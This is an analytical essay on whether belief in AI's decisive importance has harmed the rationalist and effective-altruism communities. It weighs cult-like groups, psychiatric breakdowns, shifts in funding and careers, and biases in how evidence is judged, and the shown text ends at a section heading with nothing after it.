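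Ozy Brennan's *Asterisk* essay *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025) describes what this led to in the worst of Leverage's research groups. Sessions could last six hours, and the trainers had panic attacks from their own sessions. Some researchers came to think that harmful mental processes could pass from one person to another through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes demons, at first as a metaphor. Eventually, people had to work around their colleagues' beliefs about magic even when deciding whose turn it was to pick up the groceries, and rival factions fought each other with occult rituals.

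Laurenson reports in *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0* that some employees lost touch with their families and old friends. Anders broke up most of the departments in 2019, and almost everyone left. *Post-Leverage Effects in More Detail* is a first-person account by someone who left that year. The writer spent months trying to get rid of demons, often typing on a laptop in the middle of the night, and distrusted any therapist who didn't use Leverage's methods. The writer also spent three months at home, and their mother didn't see them smile for the first two.

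These harms are serious, but none depended on a forecast about AI. Leverage and parts of the AI safety community shared the conviction that the world's future rested on a small group of unusual people.

### A breakdown at MIRI

Jessica Taylor's own story is much more closely tied to AI. From 2015 to 2017 she worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does mathematical research on AI alignment and is closely associated with Yudkowsky. In 2017 the people around her began to expect human-level AI much sooner, and MIRI became secretive, telling researchers not to ask one another what they were working on. People discouraged Taylor from publishing a blog post about when such AI would arrive, saying that an honest discussion might bring it closer. She came to feel that solving the alignment problem was uniquely her job.

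That October Taylor had a psychotic breakdown. She had been taking psychedelics to try to fix several deep mental problems at once, and had lost days of sleep. She believed that she was evil and had destroyed parts of the world with demonic powers, and for several days she was afraid to move in case she hurt someone. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and was then severely depressed for months. She knew of at least three other people in the circle around MIRI and CFAR who had gone into psychiatric hospitals, and of two suicides in the wider community.

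She asks whether it is surprising that someone who has spent a year considering whether a blog post could destroy the world would come to think that her own thoughts could. The content of a delusion is a poor guide to its cause, even when the connection is as striking as this one. People who become psychotic build their delusions from whatever is already on their minds, and she would probably have had different delusions if she had been working on search engines.

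The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied that Taylor had left out the most important cause. He thought that most, perhaps all, of the people who became psychotic had been involved with an informal circle around one man or with a group that split off from it. Alexander said the man taught that ordinary society, including MIRI and CFAR, was corrupt and traumatising, and that people should free their minds through tough conversations and, at least sometimes, a lot of psychedelics. Alexander blamed the combination of drugs and paranoia. Readers mostly sided with him, and by the time Taylor answered, his comment had 382 points and her post had fallen from more than 200 to 61.

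Alexander later spoke to the man, who denied the accusation. They agreed only that one part of the community had a cluster of related breakdowns around 2017, and that the man may not have been central to it.

In her follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), Taylor wrote that she had taken psychedelics before she talked with him much, and that at least two former MIRI employees had become psychotic without significant contact with him or with Ziz, the blogger at the centre of the splinter group. Two people who had talked with him a lot said he wasn't the main cause of their breakdowns, though a third said a fixation on him had contributed to theirs. Taylor put more weight on the work itself. MIRI expected her to think about strategy, including the possibility that a future AI might torture astronomical numbers of people. During her breakdown she extended that thinking and imagined that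 she had created hell.

One commenter combines the two accounts. In this theory, many people in the community thought of themselves as good because they worked on AI alignment. When someone persuasive told them that the organisations doing this work were a sham, several concluded that they themselves must be evil. The belief would therefore be harmful when a person's self-respect depends entirely on it, because an attack on the work is then also an attack on the person. This theory is plausible and would explain why the same arguments did not harm other listeners, but nobody has tested it.

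Drugs and lost sleep are still the simplest explanation for Taylor's breakdown, because both can bring on psychosis in people whatever their job. The secrecy probably made it worse. She was afraid to say anything critical, so she had few chances to hear from an outsider that a blog post wasn't going to end the world. Her former employer accepted that she was reporting her memories truthfully. Several people who knew both MIRI and Leverage insisted that Leverage had been far worse, and Taylor doesn't regret choosing MIRI over Google.

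### The Zizians

The Zizians are a loose group of vegan anarchists nicknamed after Ziz. They broke away from the CFAR circle because they thought it was corrupt. In 2019, police arrested Ziz and some associates who had gone to a CFAR event in masks to hand out critical pamphlets. Members believed that each half of the brain holds a separate person, and that one half can sleep while the other stays awake. People who tried to live by this theory were likely to become sleep-deprived.

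Keays (2026), in *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged*, reports that authorities link the group to six homicides across the United States. The court cases are at different stages:

| Event | What the authorities allege | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| A couple shot dead at home in Pennsylvania, New Year's Eve 2022 | Their daughter, a member of the group, arranged the killings | Prosecutors charged her in June 2026 with two counts of first-degree murder; she had denied it in a letter |
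| A Border Patrol agent shot dead after a traffic stop in Vermont, January 2025 | The driver of the car killed him | Awaiting trial in September 2026, with a possible death sentence |
| Gun offences in Maryland | The group's alleged leader broke federal gun law | Preparing in November 2026 to represent herself |

The Pennsylvania prosecutor said he didn't know who the daughter's co-conspirators were, or whether she had fired the gun. Keays's *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* (September 2026) describes a Vermont judge losing patience with how slowly the two sides were exchanging evidence. The defence lawyer had complained that the government had handed over very little after 18 months, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (2026). Fenton's *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (2026)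 covers the Maryland case, which concerns guns and not any of the deaths. None of these prosecutions had reached a verdict when the reports were written, so the allegations in the table remain unproved.

The dead also include a landlord who had survived an earlier sword attack. He was the main witness in a case against several members when another man allegedly murdered him. Brennan writes that the accused man seems to have had little contact with Ziz beyond reading her blog. If that is right, nobody had much opportunity to coerce him, and the ideas seem to have mattered more than coercion.

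Brennan's interviewees blame an obscure version of decision theory, the study of how to make rational choices, under which members should always escalate when someone threatens them. The reasoning is that nobody will bother to threaten a person who is certain never to give in. But the rule can't deter a landlord or a border guard who has never heard of it. Brennan admits that any account of the group's motives is speculative, because the group has no former members who could explain them.

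Fear of AI seems to have contributed at most indirectly to the violence. The victims these sources describe were a landlord, a border agent and an elderly couple, none of whom were building AI. Someone familiar with the group told Brennan that its worldview offered "a story in which they matter", where every action has great meaning. Small things could then seem as serious as enormous ones, so a gunfight with the police might feel like an argument about the dishes.

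In *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor adds that leading figures in the community had encouraged Ziz to consider that her overall effect on the future might be negative. That would be unkind to tell anyone, and for someone who believes the future contains a huge number of lives, it is close to being called a monster. Still, many people have felt that everything depends on them, or that they are bad for the world, without hurting anybody. Hardly anyone else adopted the rule about escalation, so it is a better explanation for the violence.

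### Why did some groups turn coercive?

Brennan is a rationalist whose interviewees for the essay included exes, former clients and the father of a child's friend. These ties gave Brennan unusual access but less distance from the subject. Brennan estimates that about six small groups in the community came to believe very strange things, though some did no harm.

Academics who study such groups often treat the beliefs as an excuse and look for the real cause in threats, exhaustion or isolation. Most of Brennan's interviewees disagreed and said the beliefs were the core of the problem. They may be right, but people usually explain their past behaviour by the reasons they had at the time, and someone who was short of sleep may not have noticed how much it affected them.

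Brennan connects the trouble to two habits rationalists admire. One is taking ideas seriously, which means following a belief to all its implications. The other is agency, the willingness to pursue a goal in unusual ways, including by breaking rules. Someone with both habits and a correct idea may do something valuable that nobody else would have tried. If the idea is wrong, that person has given up the customs that would have limited the damage. People who have stopped trusting the usual experts also sometimes trust a new authority instead of thinking for themselves.

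At Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, an appeal to high stakes served the leader. He convinced some followers that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed. By this reasoning, they should put any amount of time, money and emotional effort into making him better, because the benefit to the world would far outweigh what they gave up. This is an expected value argument with a made-up benefit. It has the same form as the argument for spending $100 on AI safety instead of bednets, and either conclusion follows if the assumed benefit is large enough.

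Belief in the decisive importance of AI leaves some people vulnerable to recruitment by anyone who promises to fix their minds. People who expect AI to cause human extinction may see no point in becoming a nurse or a novelist, yet many of them can't get jobs in AI safety. Some decide that only their procrastination or an old trauma keeps them from preventing the end of the world, and will do almost anything to be cured of it.

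The most useful evidence in the essay comes from Benton House, the first rationalist group house, which turned out well. One member, who held the belief, was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he arrived, but neither the belief nor living there ruined him. He got out of bed in the mornings by telling himself that the future of the observable universe depended on his learning to program. He learned, found a job and recovered, and he now donates to charities working on AI safety and global health.

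Benton House and the dysfunctional groups differed in how their members spent their days. Residents of Benton House learned to drive, played games and wrote blog posts, while people from the dysfunctional groups recalled tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip was a sign of disloyalty. Within Leverage, too, a team developing a cryptocurrency did better than the teams that analysed one another's minds. Brennan concludes that practical goals keep a group in touch with reality. The causation may partly run the other way, since people who are already miserable and quarrelling are more likely to spend ten hours talking about it.

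No other single cause explains every case either. Black Lotus had a domineering leader. When a follower objected to something he had done, he would consult several others and send those who agreed with him to persuade the objector. But former members of Leverage said no single person was to blame for what happened in their group, and that in the worst teams everyone was both victim and perpetrator. Drugs were important in Taylor's breakdown and in Black Lotus, but they aren't prominent in the accounts of Leverage. Most members of the harmful groups were in a precarious position because of mental illness, past abuse or a lack of affordable housing, but so were some people the community helped.

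Isolation seems the most likely common factor. Many people at Leverage got their work, housing, friends, partners and therapy from the same organisation, so anyone who left lost all of these at once. Teams also kept their research secret from one another, so the healthier teams couldn't tell that others were in trouble. One of Brennan's interviewees had seen people have very different experiences in the same group, and thought much depended on whether they felt secure enough to object or leave. Believing that the group is saving the world makes leaving even harder, because members who leave seem to be abandoning the world as well as their friends.

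### How many cases would there be anyway?

One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, only dysfunctional in more interesting ways. Abuse and murder happen everywhere, but a murder with a philosophical justification gets far more attention. Taylor similarly observes that startups in San Francisco regularly become cult-like.

Nobody can tell whether breakdowns were unusually common without knowing how many people were at risk. Counting Taylor, there were at least four psychiatric admissions in the circle around MIRI and CFAR. Suppose, for illustration, that all four were for psychosis and fell within three years, and that 3 in 10,000 people of that age normally have a first psychotic episode each year. If the circle contained 200 people, one would expect about 0.2 cases in three years, so four would be more than twenty times the expected number.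 If it contained 5,000, one would expect 4.5, so four would be normal. Taylor's count includes people who never worked for either organisation, and nobody has said how large this wider circle was.

Taylor's critics and defenders largely agree that the breakdowns happened close together in time and in one part of the community. Belief in the importance of AI was common throughout the community, so it can't explain why that part suffered more than the rest. Something specific to that part must have contributed, such as the drugs, a particular set of ideas or the tendency of troubled people to befriend one another.

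The six deaths are all linked to the same group, so they count as one case when estimating how often these communities produce killers. One case is enough to prove that a group with these roots can become dangerous, but not to tell whether the belief makes this more likely. To test that, researchers would have to list the Bay Area's group houses, startups and meditation communities in, say, 2015, including the unremarkable ones, and find out what became of each.

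## Does the framing distort what the community works on?

AI has become a much larger part of effective altruism over the past decade. A large shift of money or people can be justified, as when a hospital sends half its nurses to the emergency ward after a train crash. It is a distortion only if the reasons for it are bad or the people who made it didn't weigh the alternatives.

### How large is the shift?

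The clearest single decision to narrow the work came from 80,000 Hours, which used to research careers in many causes. In March 2025 it announced that it would concentrate on helping people work on the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a person. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) gives three reasons: companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030, few people work on the risks, and laws and norms for AI are still open to influence. The organisation kept its older articles online and kept listing jobs outside AI, with a higher bar, but said it would do "little to no investigation" into careers outside AI. It admitted that this would leave other causes more neglected and hoped that somebody else would start, for example, a careers service for nuclear security.

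Members of the movement were more evenly divided. In Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, about 1,850 people rated how much the movement should prioritise each cause. AI risk and global health tied for first, and about 70% of respondents called each a top or near-top priority. Global health had been well ahead in 2015. Since 2022, only AI and animal welfare have risen, while climate change and mental health have fallen to their lowest ratings so far. Agreement with longtermism fell slightly over the same two years, so growing enthusiasm for the far future can't explain AI's higher rating, which is probably due to news about AI.

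The most committed members lean furthest towards AI. Highly engaged respondents would give 39% of the movement's resources to longtermist causes and 30% to helping people in the near term. Less engaged respondents would give 30% to longtermist causes and 46% to near-term help. An earlier *EA Survey* found a similar gap. Either people come to accept the arguments as they spend longer with them, or those who aren't persuaded leave.

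Funding has also grown quickly. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its total giving in 2025 at just over $1 billion, at least 50% more than the year before. AI's share of the total therefore rose from roughly a quarter in 2024 to roughly a third in 2025.

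Global health didn't lose money as a result. In July 2026 the foundation raised that year's commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) describes the increase as a one-off surge. GiveWell had already lowered its bar for grants from eight times its cost-effectiveness benchmark to six times because it expected to have more to spend, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). One forum member, Dalva, called the foundation's decision a bad one that distorts funding in favour of global health, and argued that the money would do more good over ten years in AI, biosecurity or several other fields.

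The table shows how respondents to the 2024 survey wanted the movement to divide its resources and where the money went, according to a rough estimate in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026). The categories don't match exactly.

| Cause | Share that members wanted | Rough share of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Longtermist causes or catastrophic risks | 35% | 30% (20% in 2024) |
| Helping people in the near term | 37% | 50% (global health only) |
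| Helping animals in the near term | 24% | 10% |

By this standard, AI did not get too large a share in 2025, and animal welfare fell furthest short. The standard is weak, though, because the framing may have influenced what members want. The 2026 commitments could also change the shares greatly.

Work on other global catastrophes may have lost out as well. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which exists to reduce catastrophic risks of every kind, gave 86% of its 2025 money to AI and 7% to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. A reader of *Historical EA funding data* (2025) pointed out that several organisations working on other catastrophes had shrunk, which is hard to reconcile with the post's finding that Open Philanthropy's grants to these areas were about the same as in the previous five years. The post's author had also reported a squeeze on global health, but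 withdrew some of the conclusions after readers pointed out grants missing from the data.

### Has the movement stopped comparing causes?

Critics inside the movement mostly agree that AI matters. A 2025 essay crossposted to the EA Forum objects that prominent people and organisations now act as if they have finished comparing causes, and that they seem to think effective altruism led them to the right problem and they have nothing more to learn from it. The essay's main example is 80,000 Hours, because comparing causes had been central to its work.

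The writer describes a retreat run by a former EA group that had taken a more neutral name. Only three or four of about 25 people were vegetarian, where the writer would once have expected 70%. People responded politely but with slight puzzlement to a talk on earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. The writer says the story is fictionalised, so it illustrates the complaint but isn't evidence for it.

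The essay also warns that an organisation that wants to prevent extinction can lose sight of that goal. It may begin with safer, more respectable questions, hoping to gain influence that it can use later. By then its founders may have grown used to the respectable work, and the people they hired may never have cared about extinction. The writer had met graduates of an introductory AI safety course who seemed not to know that anyone worried about extinction. The usual complaint about AI safety is nearly the opposite, that talk of extinction distracts people from discrimination and other present harms.

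A commenter guessed that status was the most likely cause of this drift. Effective altruists respect people who are frugal, principled and serious about existential risk, while the wider world respects people who build better products or take up popular issues. Someone who starts seeking the second kind of respect may not notice that their goal has changed. The essay's remedy is for people to look regularly at factory farming, or at parents burying their children, and explain why their own project matters more. This takes almost no effort and would probably expose some weak projects.

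Arden Koehler, who runs the 80,000 Hours website, shared some of these worries but rejected the description of the organisation. She replied that it has always had to aim at something more concrete than "the good". It used to aim at career changes in general and now aims at careers that help AGI go well. Its chief executive had recently spent several weeks comparing problems within that area, such as AI-assisted coups, the welfare of digital minds, and AI that escapes human control. Koehler concluded that "the analysis, as you say, is not done".

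She also defended the loss of some open-ended debate, arguing that if AGI could arrive within a few years, people have less time for discussion and must act while still very uncertain. That is reasonable for an individual choosing a job this year, but more worrying for a whole movement, because a mistake is hard to notice when everyone makes it quickly.

Another defence is that the change made 80,000 Hours more honest. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, and many of its staff already treated it as their top priority. Binksmith, a colleague of Koehler's, hoped an explicit focus would make the organisation's views more transparent. The essay had already called this defence question-begging. If recruiters wanted people to do the most good, and AI was only their best guess at how, then helping someone compare causes was part of the service rather than a disguise for recruitment.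 Somebody with the right skills and enough determination might have done more good by helping animals than by working on AI.

These organisations were persuaded by real evidence. The head of Coefficient Giving, who had worked mainly on global health and US policy, at first doubted that AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. He writes in his 2025 letter that people who expected AGI soon have made much more accurate predictions than he has. His view is better evidence than that of someone who believed it from the beginning, because he changed his mind against his own specialty.

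A critic of the 80,000 Hours decision, who works on AI full time and mostly accepts strong longtermism, pointed out that AGI could be closer without being more likely to cause a catastrophe. The critic also cited survey results in which about 30% of the movement's members said they wouldn't have joined if it hadn't worked on their favourite cause. Koehler expected the new focus to put off some people and attract others, including older people and those already interested in AI, but she didn't know which effect would be larger.

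It is less clear whether these organisations still weigh the alternatives. Coefficient Giving traditionally tried to spend so that an extra dollar would do about as much good in one area as in another, which requires constantly comparing areas. Its chief executive now wants to move some attention "away from marginal trade-offs" towards more ambitious projects, since nearly every budget is growing. It has also sped up its decisions. It approved a $10 million grant for an institute that encourages mathematicians to work on AI safety 12 days after the first conversation. Faster decisions leave less time to consider other uses for the money, though the speed may well be worth the occasional bad grant.

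Comparing causes can be worth paying for even when an organisation is fairly sure it has chosen the right one. Suppose an organisation is 90% sure that AI is the best focus, and that if it is wrong, another cause would let it do twice as much good. Suppose also that spending 2% of its budget on comparing causes would give it a 50% chance of discovering the mistake if there is one. The research would then increase the good it expects to do by 5% (0.1 × 0.5 × 100%), which is more than it costs. On these invented numbers, the organisation should stop comparing only once it is more than 96% sure.

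80,000 Hours planned to look for signs that its strategy was going wrong. A forum member called untanglerfish suggested publishing these signs in advance, for instance by promising to return to other causes if investment in AI fell below a stated amount or models failed a stated test by 2030. Such a promise would be useful because an organisation that has spent five years hiring AI specialists will find it hard to conclude that it no longer needs them. But it would reveal only a mistake about timing, since an extra careers adviser could still have done more good elsewhere even if AGI arrived on schedule.

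The framing itself has also influenced recruitment, separately from news about AI. In June 2022, five months before the release of ChatGPT, the grantmaker Claire Zabel recommended that people focused on existential risk put more emphasis in their outreach on ideas such as the "most important century" and less on effective altruism and longtermism. MacAskill, who quotes her advice, thinks it may have been right then but that the movement has since gone too far in that direction. He blames the rapid progress of AI and the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors.

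### MacAskill's third way

In October 2025 MacAskill proposed that effective altruism take on the whole transition to a world with AGI, rather than fade into AI safety or return to global health and animals. His list of neglected questions includes what character AI systems should have, whether they can suffer and should have rights, how to stop a small group from using AI to seize power, and who should govern space. He would keep the existing causes. About 15% of members would work mainly on the new ones at first, rising to 30% or more, and at least 30% of introductory courses would cover them.

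His main argument is that these problems are about as important as making AI safe and preventing pandemics, but far fewer people work on them. Training programmes already produce technical safety researchers, who can start at some AI companies on about $1 million a year, including shares, but hardly anyone trains people to think about AI-assisted coups. Timing is another reason to work on them. A 20-year-old student who needs three years to become useful will start contributing to AI safety in 2028 at the earliest, which may be too late, but questions such as the rights of AI systems will still be open after the first AGI arrives.

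Adding new causes to the list is a good answer to the charge that the movement has stopped thinking, because it gives people more to choose from again. It only partly answers someone who works on malaria, since every new cause concerns the future with AI. MacAskill regards his own focus on AI as a plan for the next five years, because better-than-human AI may not arrive within ten years.

Nick Laing, a commenter, thought MacAskill had judged the movement too much by its ideas. Laing argued that charities and animal campaigns were making steady progress without intellectual breakthroughs, and that moving experienced people to the latest cause could waste what they had built. MacAskill replied that the aim is to do the most good, not just a lot of good, and that movements often keep their old priorities for too long, as with environmentalists who oppose nuclear power.

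The LessWrong writer Wei Dai raised a more serious problem, which is that some of the new questions may be impossible to answer in time. Knowing how to treat AI systems well may require an understanding of consciousness, for example, and philosophers could need decades to reach one. If a movement were set up to solve these problems, its members' jobs and reputations would depend on having promising solutions, so they might resist the conclusion that the world needs a long pause in AI development. MacAskill's plan to correct the existing distortion would then create another.

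MacAskill, who favours a pause once AI reaches human level, argued that short delays are worth the most. If the value of extra time grows with its logarithm, stretching an intelligence explosion from six months to a year is worth as much as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and is much easier to achieve. Wei Dai replied that several problems may all need solving, which changes how the value of extra time grows. In his example, the chance of solving one problem after x years is 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10), and the chance of solving all four such problems is that figure raised to the fourth power, assuming that success on one doesn't affect the others.

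| Length of the pause | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% |
| 20 years | 88% | 59% |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% |

With one problem, the second decade adds only half as much as the first. With four, it adds slightly more, 27 percentage points compared with 25. Going from six months to a year adds only about one point. The formula is invented, like MacAskill's logarithm, and neither is based on evidence about how quickly anyone could solve these problems. But if a near-perfect future depends on solving all of them, short pauses achieve much less than MacAskill hopes.

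Another commenter, Michael Dickens, argued in April 2026 that if MacAskill wants a pause at human-level AI, preparing for one should be at or near the top of his list of priorities, since it would need treaties, agreed limits and ways to track computer chips. Raymond D, a commenter who works on some of the neglected questions, worried about who would take them up, because effective altruists tend to think about individuals and consequences, which may be the wrong way to study how AI changes whole cultures. He said he wouldn't press a button that doubled the number of people in these fields by adding mostly consequentialists.

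### Should careful people build it first?

Believing that the stakes are decisive can also lead people to build the technology they fear. The reasoning, which Anthropic has used to explain its own existence, begins with the assumption that somebody will develop powerful AI soon whatever any one company does. Its proponents add that researchers need access to the most capable models to learn how to make them safe, and that a leading company can show competitors and governments that precautions are practical. They conclude that it is better for careful people to be at the front than to leave it to others.

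People in the AI safety community have helped put this idea into practice. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI, and Karnofsky joined its board, partly to influence how it handled safety. Several OpenAI employees later left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, and has worked there since 2025.

Karnofsky has disclosed the marriage and the financial interest that comes with it. Both are reasons to look for independent opinions on whether the world is better off with Anthropic in the race, but not to reject his forecasts, which other people can check against the progress of AI. In his "most important century" series, he himself contrasted a "caution" frame, in which the main aim is for everyone to avoid disaster, with a "competition" frame, in which the main concern is who develops the technology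 first. He worried that people would find competition more exciting and give it too much weight.

Critics reply that acting on the first assumption helps make it true. Every new company attracts investors and pushes its rivals to move faster. A careful company also has to release competitive products to pay for its research, so it may end up taking the risks it was meant to prevent.

Whether the argument holds depends on how much a new company speeds up the race. Suppose that AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if a careful company stays out. If the company enters, it has a one in three chance of leading, and its lead would halve the danger. The risk falls to 1/3 × 10% + 2/3 × 20%, or about 17%. But if its entry also makes the race a quarter more dangerous, whoever leads, the risk is 1/3 × 12.5% + 2/3 × 25%, or about 21%, which is higher than if it had stayed out. On these numbers,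 the company lowers the risk only if its entry makes the race less than a fifth more dangerous. Nobody has measured this effect, and the company's founders are badly placed to estimate it fairly.

Effective altruists still disagree about the movement's involvement in AI companies. In the discussion of MacAskill's post, Laing listed Anthropic's position at the frontier among effective altruism's recent successes, while another commenter was angry that people who had risen through the movement were now trying to accelerate AI. 80,000 Hours gives jobs at AI companies as an example of work in which people can accidentally do a lot of harm. Coefficient Giving thinks many employees of these companies could achieve more by leaving to start their own safety projects, and in September 2026 it launched a programme to find and fund such founders.

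Money makes it harder to judge the argument on its merits. Some of the people Coefficient Giving tries to hire think they could do about as much good in safety jobs at large AI companies, where they could earn millions of dollars a year. MacAskill expects hundreds of people whose wealth depends on AI to donate billions, and Coefficient Giving is planning for a wave of such gifts. Charities that hope to receive this money have a reason to want AI companies to prosper, even if they also want those companies to slow down. People find this kind of influence hard to detect in themselves, though this doesn't show that anyone has changed a grant or softened a criticism because of it.

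### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

People outside the movement often make the broader accusation that talk of existential risk draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds gaps in this argument. For instance, warnings about extinction became prominent at about the same time as investment in AI surged, but ChatGPT could explain both. The paper accepts that the warnings could distract people if they are very abstract, concern only future systems and explicitly play down present harms.

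Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the accusation on the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how significant each would be if it happened.

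The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. If the distraction hypothesis were true, the same headlines should have lowered ratings of immediate harms. The table shows their effect on those ratings, compared with the control group. The last column is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many hypotheses the researchers tested.

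| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

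Only one of the seven effects is in the direction the critics predict. It is the largest and just misses the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, but it disappeared in the third experiment, which had more participants. Respondents in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. The study is good evidence that reading a few headlines about extinction doesn't make ordinary people stop caring about bias or unemployment.

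The result is much weaker evidence about people who have spent years in the AI safety community. Participants read five headlines and answered questions straight afterwards, whereas community members hear the argument from colleagues and friends, and some build careers on it. Participants could also worry more about every danger at once, but a researcher choosing a job or a foundation with a fixed budget has to give something up. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result doesn't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

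Even the foundation's grants aren't yet enough to answer that question, because its growing budget lets it spend more on nearly everything. They will be a test if the expected donations don't arrive and Coefficient Giving has to choose between AI safety and GiveWell's recommendations, each of which is due to get about $1 billion in 2026.

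## Does the framing distort how members judge evidence?

People can compare causes carefully and still reach the wrong answer if their community filters the evidence they see. Critics have described several ways this could happen in AI safety, none of which requires anyone to be dishonest or stupid.

### Who joins, and who decides

A critic on the EA Forum, who had spent several years around people in AI safety, argues that the field attracts those who already find the danger vivid. People who feel that superintelligence is a few years away have a strong reason to work in it, while those who find the idea far-fetched do something else. The people who joined early become senior, choose the research questions and award the grants, and newcomers pick up their outlook. The critic admits that this comes from general impressions.

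The same outlook affects what counts as evidence. When a new model scores higher on a test of its abilities, people in the field are alarmed. The critic thinks they rarely ask how well such tests measure abilities, or how well abilities predict real harm. In a debate, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, asked Sayash Kapoor to give his own story of how the future would go. Kapoor and Narayanan later wrote that this kind of forecasting is meaningful only within the worldview of Kokotajlo's side. That side can take the lack of a rival story as a sign that sceptics have no alternative, but the sceptics think nobody can write such a story reliably.

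A commenter objected that the wider AI safety community isn't like this. The commenter said that people there describe a catastrophe as likely enough to work on but not almost certain, and that they also worry about war, pandemics and inequality. The critic agreed and limited the claim to AI safety people within effective altruism.

Most fields select their members in a similar way. Few people who think the climate is fine become climate scientists, but that doesn't cast doubt on the temperature record. It does mean outsiders learn little when people in a field agree that their field is important. They learn more from someone who came to the subject with other commitments, as the head of Coefficient Giving did.

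### Explaining critics away

The critic also says members tend to believe that people who disagree with them haven't seriously engaged with the arguments, reason badly, are evil, or are terrified and trying to cope. Any of these explanations may be true of a particular person, but a member who can always choose one of them never has to treat disagreement as evidence. The coping explanation is the hardest to answer because members can take a critic's calm as a further sign of coping.

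Members sometimes have good reason to dismiss critics. One LessWrong member hesitated for years to accept that AI is extremely risky, because clever people might have argued them into a false belief. Reading replies from critics such as the economist Robin Hanson, who seemed to miss the main points, helped change their mind. The member has since found critics who address most of those points, and still thinks AI is extremely risky, though some of these critics may have a better idea of what to do about it. It is sensible to judge a debate by how well critics reply, but a reader who is already half persuaded will probably find the replies weaker than a neutral reader would.

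### Why sceptics never agree with one another

The economist Philip Trammell, quoted at length in the LessWrong post *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, argues that a perfectly fair debate can also mislead believers. People hear a first round of arguments for an unusual claim and judge the strength of each with some random error. Those who aren't convinced leave, and the rest go on to the next round. After a few rounds, most of the people who know the whole case believe it, even if most randomly chosen people would not believe it after hearing all the arguments.

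Suppose the case has ten steps, 1,000 people hear the first one, and 80% of listeners accept each step and go on to the next. Then 200 people leave at the first step, 160 leave at the second, and only 107 reach the end. The 893 sceptics have no common objection, since the largest group, who left at the first step, is only 22% of the total. Each sceptic also rejected a step that four out of five people who considered it accepted. So whether or not the claim is true, the 107 believers can truthfully say that people who know the arguments agree with them, and they can say that each critic is making a mistake most people can see.

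A forecaster who was uneasy with high estimates of AI risk noted that some enthusiasts said every newcomer had a different reason for rejecting their account of AI doom, so they had to persuade people one at a time. The forecaster added that a small, clever community had spent years looking for arguments that AGI is dangerous, while no community had put as much effort into the opposite case. Someone who thinks the idea is nonsense is unlikely to spend a career refuting it. A commenter on the EA Forum replied that a true claim would also attract many arguments in its favour. The commenter added that both sides had probably found most of their good arguments after so many years of debate, so extra effort on one side would matter less.

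Trammell's model overstates how easily believers can be persuaded to leave. In the example, one more step of the same kind, such as a good new objection, should persuade about 21 of the 107 to leave. One commenter observed that committed believers in a minority view usually resist new objections more than other people do. If so, luck can't fully explain why they agree, and they must also share either a bias or a good reason for their view.

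Another commenter on LessWrong suggested setting out the case for halting AI research as numbered premises, and offered six, including that superintelligence may not be far off and that nobody knows how to align it. Critics could then say which premise they reject. A direct test of Trammell's idea would be to pay randomly chosen people to hear the whole case along with the best replies. If most of them were persuaded, the filter couldn't be the main reason believers agree.

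A community can have bad habits of reasoning and still be right about the technology, and the forecaster's own estimates show the risk of relying too much on such doubts. After allowing for selection and social pressure, the forecaster gave a 10% chance of doom and a 40% chance that advanced, power-seeking AI would be possible and affordable by 2070. The 40% now looks far too low.

### An old story about the end of the world

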